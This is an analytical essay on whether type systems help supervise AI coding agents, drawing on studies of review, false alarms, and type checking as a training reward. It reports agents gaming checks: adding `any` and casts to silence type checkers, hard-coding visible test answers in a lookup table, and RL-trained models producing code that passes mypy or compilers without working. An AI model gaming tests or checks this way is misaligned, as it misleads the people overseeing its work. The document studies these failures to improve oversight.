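José Valim created Elixir, a dynamic language, but agrees with Ronacher about writing types out. Valim (2026), in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*, points out that type inference spares people tedious work, but tedium isn't a problem for agents. Explicit types give the compiler, other agents and human readers more information.

Valim also argues from theory that a designer who insists on full inference has to give up some expressive power, because the languages in which a compiler can infer every type are generally a subset of those in which it can check every type. Lean could check the type of the sorting function, for example, but no compiler could have inferred from the code alone that the author wanted an ordered permutation. Valim sees less reason to give up that power if agents can write the types and even the proofs.

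Valim disagrees with advocates of static types that guarantees have to come before the program runs. A garbage collector, for example, prevents many memory errors at run time by automatically freeing unused memory. Elixir splits a program into isolated processes that communicate only by messages, so if a type error crashes the process handling one customer's order, other customers' orders can continue. This isolation limits the damage, but it doesn't repair the failed order or protect against a wrong price that causes no crash.

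Valim therefore expects languages to combine four ways of making software more reliable: making invalid programs hard to express, establishing properties before the program runs, enforcing them while it runs, and testing. As an advocate of a dynamic language, Valim has an interest in looking beyond static types. But the evidence does have a gap here, because a benchmark that scores a program by its tests gives no credit for containing a failure.

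Valim and Ronacher disagree about syntax. Ronacher, a Python developer, reluctantly concludes that Python's significant indentation causes agents trouble. Valim has used agents to write code in languages as different as CSS, Rust and Lean, and thinks syntax matters much less to agents than to people. He also thinks that designing a language to save tokens means building for the limitations of today's models.

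### Review and maintenance

Some of these arguments are that types help the people who read an agent's code, a benefit that a solve rate can't measure. If two agents make the same change and both versions pass the tests, they get the same score, even if the types in one version let a reviewer finish in half the time or notice a mistake the tests missed.

Code review matters more as agents write more code. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents opened over 40 per cent of pull requests (proposed changes that wait for others to accept them) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. About 87 per cent of the agents' pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79 per cent of other pull requests.

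GitHub says that stronger type systems can "reduce review churn" and make AI-generated changes easier to reason about, but its post has no measurements of review. The closest evidence is the 2013 experiment by Hanenberg's team, in which people navigated undocumented Java faster than equivalent Groovy, though they were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's.

Types can also make review harder by giving the reviewer more code to read. Endoh's agent wrote 39 per cent more lines for the same clone of Git with mypy than without it. Ronacher thinks longer code is worth it if it is less ambiguous, but that is true only if the annotations are accurate.

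Most of the practitioners' claims could be tested with a suitable benchmark, and some already have been:

| Claim | A test of it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rust code that compiles is nearly correct | Hidden tests on programs that compile | False for contest problems with an older model |
| Agents do better in typed languages | Solve rates on tasks of equal difficulty | No difference found |
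| Agents do better when types are written out | The same typed code with and without optional annotations | No direct test |
| Running code that fails its type check misleads agents | TypeScript with and without a block on running such code | No direct test |
| Isolated processes make up for missing static checks | Plant faults and count the requests that fail | No direct test |
| Types make agents' changes easier to review | Timed reviews of changes with planted mistakes | No direct test |
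| Types keep agents' code easy to change | A long series of changes to one codebase | No direct test |

Ronacher suggests judging a language by how many edits and attempts an agent needs for common tasks. The Pyrefly team similarly counted agents' steps, but its tasks were independent of one another. To test maintenance, each task would have to start from the code the previous agent left behind, in two copies of the codebase, one with types and one without. Bad decisions could then accumulate, and results on the later tasks would show whether types had limited them.

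## Type errors as an oversight signal for coding agents

A person supervising several coding agents can't read every line they write and needs a quick way to find the patches (proposed changes) that deserve attention. A type checker's value for this depends on how much time and compute a check takes, how many wrong patches it rejects, how many correct ones it rejects by mistake, and how easily an agent can get a patch accepted without doing the task properly. The same criteria apply to tests and review.

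### Cost and speed

If the code already has type annotations, a type check needs no preparation for each new task. Tests require somebody to decide what the code should do in particular cases, and review takes a person's time or at least one call to a model.

Type checks can be slow in large projects. *tsrs* (Schwenk, 2026) reports that a port of TypeScript to Rust, written entirely by agents, cut the type check at the software company Owner from 80 seconds to 7. An agent that checks its work after each of 50 edits would then wait about 6 minutes in total instead of 67. The port is useful only if it reports the same errors as the original checker, which the timings don't establish. Microsoft has also rewritten the TypeScript compiler in a faster language, Go.

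The difference in overhead is easiest to see in training, where software has to score thousands of programs. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that running tests roughly doubled the training time of two models, compared with simple checks of format and syntax. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, added little time. In *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), compiler and style checks added almost no overhead, while a model acting as judge required one extra call for every program.

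Type annotations also require extra work that these timings don't include. For example, agents in the Rails experiment spent time on type tools.

### What a clean check shows

Suppose an agent writes 2,000 patches and 35 per cent of them, or 700, are wrong. If 95 per cent of the wrong patches still type-check, the checker rejects 35 and accepts 665. If it also accepts all 1,300 correct patches, the chance that an accepted patch is wrong is

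665 / (665 + 1,300) ≈ 34 per cent.

A clean result has lowered the chance of error by about one percentage point. In general, if w is the share of patches that are wrong, a is the share of wrong patches that pass, and b is the share of correct patches that pass, then

P(wrong | clean) = wa / (wa + (1 − w)b).

The table shows how the result depends on a, assuming that every correct patch passes (b = 1).

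| Wrong patches that still type-check | Chance of error after a clean check, if 35% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 34% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 30% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 21% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 3% | 0.6% |

To halve a 35 per cent chance of error, the checker would have to reject about 61 per cent of the wrong patches. That is plausible for some kinds of work, such as adding a parameter to a function with dozens of calls, where most mistakes would leave a call that doesn't match the new signature. It is also plausible if the types are unusually precise, such as separate types for pounds and pence, or if they contain a full specification, as long as it isn't too weak.

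For programs written from scratch, the first two rows of the table are more realistic. In the experiment by Mündler and colleagues, where the models had no compiler to help them, 42 per cent of all the programs were wrong, compared with 36 per cent of those that compiled. But if an agent has already run the checker and fixed every error, a supervisor learns nothing new by running the same checker again. The supervisor could still learn something from a stricter setting or a different tool.

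A fast check can be worth running even if passing it is only weak evidence that a patch is correct. At 7 seconds per patch, checking all 2,000 patches takes about four hours of computing time and finds 35 wrong ones, or about one every seven minutes. At 80 seconds per patch, finding each one takes 76 minutes. The 1,965 patches that pass still need almost as much scrutiny as before.

A good test suite rejects a larger share of wrong patches. If 30 per cent of wrong patches and 98 per cent of correct ones pass the tests, the chance that an accepted patch is wrong falls from 35 to 14 per cent. If a type checker then rejects one in twenty of the wrong patches that passed, that chance falls by less than another percentage point. These figures are invented, but whenever two checks are used together, the benefit of the second depends on how many of the errors missed by the first it catches.

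Tests also miss much that a human reviewer would object to. In *Study Finds Half of AI-Generated SWE-bench Pull Requests Would Not Be Merged*, mustaphah summarises a study of patches that agents wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after the researchers allowed for inconsistency among maintainers. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the project, so this doesn't mean half the patches were incorrect.

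### False alarms

The calculation above assumes that the checker never rejects a correct patch. If it does, a rejection is weaker evidence that a patch is wrong. Suppose again that 35 per cent of patches are wrong and that the checker rejects 5 per cent of those. If it also rejects 1 per cent of the correct patches, 73 per cent of the rejected patches are wrong. If it rejects 5 per cent of the correct patches, only 35 per cent of the rejected patches are wrong, the same share as among all patches.

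In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write Python solutions to 519 programming problems, then ran tests and mypy on each solution. Before any further training, 59 per cent of the programs passed all the tests. Mypy reported problems in 82 per cent of those passing programs, and these reports were false alarms for a supervisor looking for incorrect programs.

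Many of the errors may have come from mypy's settings, because the researchers wanted fully annotated code and had mypy report missing annotations. In one of their examples, mypy reported that a function for converting temperatures had no declared return type, which doesn't affect what the function does. It also reported that the function divided a temperature declared as a string, which is a real contradiction in the code. A supervisor who only counts errors would treat the two reports alike.

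Further training taught the model to satisfy both the tests and mypy, after which mypy reported problems in only 8 per cent of programs. Of those rejected programs, 60 per cent passed all their tests, compared with 67 per cent of all programs, so a rejection was very weak evidence that a program was wrong.

In an existing project, old and irrelevant errors also cause false alarms, and they distracted agents in the Pyrefly team's experiments. A supervisor can avoid most of these by looking only at errors the patch introduces. Tests and reviewers also reject correct work. OpenAI found flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers in the pull-request study weren't fully consistent.

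### Getting past the checker

An agent can satisfy a type checker without fixing anything. In this TypeScript example, `reply` has arrived from another company's server, and nothing guarantees that it describes a parcel:

```ts
type Parcel = { price: number; note?: string };
declare const reply: unknown;

const a: any = reply;                   // turns off checking for a
const b = reply as unknown as Parcel;   // a cast: treat reply as a Parcel
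const c = b.note!.length;               // "!" asserts that there is a note
```

All three lines pass the type checker, but none of them tests the data at runtime. The last one crashes if the parcel has no note.

In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) counted constructs that bypass type checking in TypeScript pull requests on GitHub. They used search patterns and then GPT-4o to select requests that changed types, which left 545 by agents and 269 by people. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per request, compared with 0.24 for people. Agents also used more casts and more non-null assertions (`!`).

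A few requests probably account for much of the difference in `any`. The gap of 1.92 corresponds to a reported standardised effect of 0.32, so the standard deviation must be about 6, several times either average. The agents also differed, with Cursor adding 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed and GitHub's Copilot removing more than it added.

The count doesn't adjust for the size of a pull request. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that agents' merged pull requests tend to be smaller than people's, which suggests that size is not the explanation, but it compared pull requests of all kinds. In the sample that Lee and co-authors selected, agents used about twice as many different type features per pull request as people did, so their pull requests may have contained more typed code and more places for an `any`.

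Human review doesn't seem to have filtered these requests very strictly, though it seems to have been stricter with the agents' requests than with the human ones. Among requests that received a decision, reviewers accepted 52 per cent of the agents' and 91 per cent of the human ones. Lee and colleagues report acceptance rates across all requests, which were 45.8 per cent for the agents and 25.3 per cent for humans, and warn that type problems may be accumulating unnoticed. The overall human rate is lower apparently because most of the human requests had received no decision. People rejected only 2.6 per cent of them, compared with 42.6 per cent of the agents' requests.

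Evidence on other escape hatches is much thinner:

| Escape hatch | What it does | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript `any` | Turns off checking for a value | 2.16 and 0.24 additions per request |
| TypeScript casts and `!` | Override the checker's conclusion | More in agents' requests |
| Python `# type: ignore` | Hides the errors on a line | No comparison known |
| Rust `unwrap` | Takes a value that may be missing, and crashes if it is | No comparison known |
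| Rust `unsafe` | Allows operations that the compiler can't check | No comparison known |
| Lean `sorry` | Stands in for a missing proof | No comparison known |

*AdaTrans* (2026), a system in which a model translates C programs into Rust, used `unsafe` in about 1 per cent of the translations that passed its checks. A model without the system's extra help used it just as rarely. c2rust, a rule-based translator that uses no language model, put 98 per cent of its lines inside `unsafe` blocks. C allows many operations that safe Rust forbids, so c2rust's figure is a poor guide to how often a Rust programmer would use `unsafe`.

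Rust also has a setting, `forbid(unsafe_code)`, that makes the compiler reject any `unsafe` block. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) tested older OpenAI models on the same kind of translation. One of them, o3-mini, often added this setting to its programs, but it was the least reliable of the models and had the highest rate of hallucinations. The presence of the setting is therefore poor evidence that the rest of the program is sound when the agent added it.

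We do not yet know whether bans imposed by a supervisor lead to more correct code. Lee and colleagues did not study the effect of users' type-safety requirements, and no experiment appears to have compared agents with and without a ban on escape hatches. The closest evidence comes from *Fixed or Deleted?*, where deletions rose once nothing checked for them. This suggests that agents evade less when software checks for evasion.

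Banning one way of evading the type checker may only lead an agent to use another. A rule against writing `any` would catch the first of the three TypeScript lines above and miss the other two. If all three were banned, the agent could still make up a default value, such as a price of 0, which has the right type and leaves no escape hatch to count. Lean makes evasion easier to detect because it can list every unproved assumption that a theorem depends on, including any `sorry`.

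The agent also should not be able to edit the project's configuration, because it could then weaken the checker without touching the code. A supervisor can prevent this by running the check on a separate copy of the project with fixed settings. This would also guard against leftovers such as the link that made a broken test pass in Endoh's benchmark.

Agents can game tests as well. In *SpecBench* (2026), an agent asked to write a C compiler instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table, passing 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. In another case, which *SpecBench* does not regard as deliberate, every feature passed its own visible tests but the features didn't work together, and the program passed only 35 per cent of the hidden tests.

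A supervisor can detect hard-coded test answers by keeping some tests hidden. A type checker has no equivalent safeguard, because its rules are public and an agent can run the checker any number of times. Reviewers can look for both kinds of evasion, but they have to notice an `any` or a suspicious lookup table in a large patch.

### Type-checking as a training reward

Gaps in a check matter more when it is used to train a model than when it is used on a single task. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, software scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored well. If the score comes from a type checker, the model will more often write code that satisfies the checker, whether or not that makes the program more correct.

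To test this directly, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder with a reward for passing tests, a reward for passing mypy with no reported problems, or a mixture of the two. The table shows the results for the 7B model. The last column is calculated from the share of programs that passed the tests, the share that passed mypy, and the share that passed both.

| Reward | Wrong, all programs | Passed mypy | Wrong, among those that passed mypy |
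|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.0% | 15.8% | 31.7% |
| Tests only | 33.3% | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| Mypy only | 43.6% | 94.4% | 42.7% |
| Tests and mypy | 33.3% | 92.3% | 32.8% |

With mypy as the only reward, the model learned to write programs that almost always passed mypy but were slightly less correct than before. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did far worse: nearly all its programs passed mypy, but the share that passed the tests fell from 19.7 to 4.4 per cent. In an earlier experiment that rewarded a model only for avoiding security problems, it learned to write empty programs or comments.

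Adding the type checker mypy to the test reward did not raise the solve rate of the two larger models. The 7B model's rate stayed at 66.7 per cent, and the 3B model's fell slightly, from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent. The 0.5B model's rate rose from 25.1 to 30.6 per cent. The mixed reward also produced much better annotated programs, which was one of the researchers' aims.

The last column also shows how useful mypy is for supervision. After training on tests alone, passing mypy was a fairly good sign that a program was correct, because only 19 per cent of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 33 per cent overall. After training on both, passing mypy was almost no evidence of correctness. The other two model sizes show the same pattern.

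This could have happened without the model evading the checker. Only about 80 programs passed mypy in each of the first two rows, and those may have been short answers to easy problems, which give mypy less to report. Once the model annotated everything, wrong programs passed about as often as correct ones. Whatever the cause, a supervisor who relied on mypy would have lost a useful signal by also using mypy as a reward.

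The other experiments used somewhat different rewards. nilenso's *Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that received partial credit for passing the type checker, more for compiling and the most for passing tests. The share of attempts that compiled rose from two in ten to seven in ten. The share of correct programs rose less, and many attempts that would previously have failed the type check now compiled but failed the tests.

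One of the published examples, a function meant to read exchange rates from a list of strings, shows how this can happen. The original model called `String.split_on_comma`, which isn't in OCaml's standard library, so its program couldn't compile. The trained model used the real function `String.split_on_char`, but its program gives every rate the name "USD-EUR", whatever currencies the input contains. nilenso presents the pair as an example of a change in style and doesn't discuss the hard-coded name.

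The model also got partial credit in several ways without writing working code. In one run, it repeated the markers for the beginning and end of a program. In another, a mistake in the reward gave credit for badly formatted code blocks, and the model produced many of them. Removing partial credit would not have been an easy fix, because the developer had chosen it to give a weak model more to learn from than a reward only for passing every test, which gave it almost nothing.

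Success rates can also stay low after training with partial credit. *Scheduled Partial Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models* describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with a reward that combined a static-analysis score with credit for valid syntax, running without a crash and producing some output. After training, 63 per cent of the model's programs had valid syntax, but it passed at least one test on only 9 per cent of the problems.

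Yang and colleagues trained a 3B model to write small web applications. When the reward came only from the compiler and a style checker, about 74 per cent of the programs compiled, but the model had learned to write minimal page outlines, filled with placeholders and repeated text, that appeared blank. Adding a model that read the code and judged whether it did the task restored the gains in quality. The compiler mainly checked that the code could be converted and displayed, which is a weaker check than strict type checking.

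Static checks did better in the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, who used the score from Pylint. They call it a strong alternative to a test reward, because it did better overall for three of their four models. The gains were small and uneven, though:

| Model | HumanEval: before → Pylint reward → test reward | MBPP: before → Pylint reward → test reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 88.4 → 85.4 → 91.5 | 82.5 → 86.2 → 85.2 |
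| Seed-Coder 8B | 84.8 → 85.4 → 84.8 | 85.2 → 86.8 → 86.2 |
| DiffuCoder 7B | 65.2 → 67.7 → 59.1 | 70.1 → 72.5 → 72.0 |
| Dream-Coder 7B | 70.1 → 73.8 → 68.3 | 76.5 → 78.6 → 78.0 |

(The figures are solve rates in per cent. Each arrow points to the alternative in the next column, and the model received only one of the two rewards.) Seed-Coder solved only one more problem on HumanEval. Each result also comes from a single training run, so repeating the training could change the order.

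Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes rewarding an agent after every step, using errors from the Python type checker Pyright. Leaving out the parts that concern safe editing and finding the right piece of code, the reward for step t is

r(t) = k × (D(t − 1) − D(t)),

where D(t) is the number of reported errors after the step and k is a positive constant. If the agent goes from five errors to three, it receives 2k. Over a whole task, the rewards add up to k times the difference between the first and last error counts, so an agent can't gain by repeatedly creating errors and fixing them. It could still gain by hiding them with `# type: ignore`, or by deleting the code that causes them. Zhang intends the reward to supplement one for completing the task, and gives a design and proofs but no training results.

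*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such training methods, recommends basing the reward on running the code when tests exist. None of these experiments used a frontier model. A stronger model might gain less from learning to write valid code because it already does so most of the time.

### Whether failures vanish or move

Adding a type checker to a coding agent's workflow almost always reduces the number of type errors. The programs that would have had those errors may now be correct, or they may be well-typed but still wrong, with the type errors replaced by errors the checker can't detect.

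The best evidence that failures disappear comes from experiments with repairs and hidden tests. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that when models got compiler feedback while still writing Rust code, fewer programs failed to compile and more worked correctly than with feedback on finished code alone. The gain on Meta's internal tasks supports the same conclusion. So do the well-typed Shplait repairs, 97.9 per cent of which passed their tests, though each program had only one planted error.

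Most of the evidence that programs still fail in other ways once their type errors are removed comes from programs that models write from scratch. When Mündler and colleagues enforced types during generation, only about a third of the additional programs that compiled were correct. In the contest-problem census, feedback removed type errors far more often than it produced correct programs. The OCaml training run and the blank web pages show the same pattern when models are rewarded.

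Both can happen in one experiment, so the useful measurement is how many failures do each. An experimenter could give agents the same tasks with and without a type checker, chosen at random, and sort every final program by hidden tests and by a count of new escape hatches. In this invented example, the two possible outcomes have the same number of type errors:

| Outcome per 100 tasks | No checker | Checker, failures mostly vanish | Checker, failures mostly move |
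|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 70 | 61 |
| Wrong, no new escape hatch | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| Wrong, with a new escape hatch | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Type error remains | 15 | 5 | 5 |

A supervisor who tracked only type errors would see them fall from 15 to 5 in both cases. The hidden tests distinguish the two cases, and the escape hatches show how some of the failures moved. The experimenter would need to count type errors with the same fixed settings in every condition, and someone other than the agent would need to write the hidden tests.

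Type checking can also replace crashes with wrong results, which are often harder to find. A call to an invented function crashes the first time it runs, while a wrong exchange rate can go unnoticed for months. The experiment should record whether each remaining failure is a crash or a wrong result, and how long a reviewer takes to find it. A checker that turned ten crashes into five silent errors would raise the solve rate but could make the supervisor's job harder.
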